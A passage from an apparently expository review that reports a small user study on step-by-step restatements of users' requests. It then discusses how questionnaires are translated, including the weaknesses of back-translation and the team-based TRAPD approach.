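In the user study, 12 people used a version with the restatements, and another 12 used one that instead encouraged them to break the task into steps themselves and specify the kind of result they wanted. Everyone completed all three tasks. The group with restatements took longer on average (33 minutes compared with 28) and made more attempts at each task, but neither difference was statistically significant.

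The groups differed more in how they recovered from failures. People with restatements were better at recognizing when a result was partly right. They moved on to the next step of a solution 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. In interviews, they said the steps helped them check the work and trust the results.

Because everyone eventually succeeded, the study can't show whether restatements stop people from accepting wrong answers. The participants also knew what they were looking for and had tables of only 20 to 30 rows, so they could have noticed many mistakes without the restatement.

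### Translating questionnaires

Researchers who translate questionnaires have relied on back-translation since Brislin made it widely known. *Reliability and validity of the simplified Chinese version* (2026), on a muscle and joint health questionnaire, describes a typical procedure. Two translators independently translated the questionnaire into Chinese, and a committee merged their versions. Two more translators, who had not seen the original, translated the merged version back into English. The committee compared the results with the original, and 15 patients then tried out the Chinese questionnaire.

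Back-translation is one of several safeguards in this procedure, but researchers often skip the others. *A COSMIN-based systematic review of the measurement properties of cross-cultural versions* (2026) examined five translations of a questionnaire about unhealthy obsession with healthy eating. All five teams used back-translation, four of them adequately. Only two had an expert committee review the translation, only two tested it on readers, and two did neither.

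Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, tested the method on records from a large European quality-of-life survey. The survey's checkers had compared the back-translations with the original, and Behr had other people repeat the comparison. They were inconsistent in what they flagged, so the outcome depended partly on who made the comparison.

Behr also had native speakers check the translations themselves. Back-translation had found some of the problems, but it had missed many others and raised quite a few false alarms. Unlike the studies with physicians and neighbors, this comparison directly tests for faults that didn't show in the English text.

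Walde and Völlm (2023), in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, quote one of Behr's examples. The survey asked about child care services and long-term care services. The German version used "Pflegedienste", which was translated back as "care services", and the two English texts matched. But the German word refers only to care for people who are ill or elderly, so it makes no sense in a question about child care. Even an attentive reader of the two English texts would have approved the translation, because "care services" covers both kinds of care.

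Back-translation can also make translations worse. Walde and Völlm warn that the check may lead translators to stay too close to the original wording. A question adapted to another culture will differ from the original when translated back, even if the adaptation improved it.

For these reasons, many survey methodologists prefer a team approach called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two or more translators work separately, then discuss their versions with experts on surveys and on the subject. An adjudicator settles any disagreements, and the team tests the result on readers and records its decisions. According to *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* (2024), the European Social Survey and other large projects use variants of TRAPD.

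Walde and Völlm used TRAPD for a questionnaire about how restricted patients feel in secure psychiatric hospitals. Four translators agreed on a German version, which 17 patients then tested in two rounds. The first round showed that it still needed changes. Such testing can reveal that readers misunderstand an accurately translated question, which comparing the English original with its back-translation could not show.

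It is hard to measure how much better the team approach is. Behr and Hanke (2019), who planned an experiment to compare it with back-translation, caution that the people at each stage may affect the result as much as the method does. TRAPD needs several people who know both languages, and back-translation appeals most to users who don't have them.
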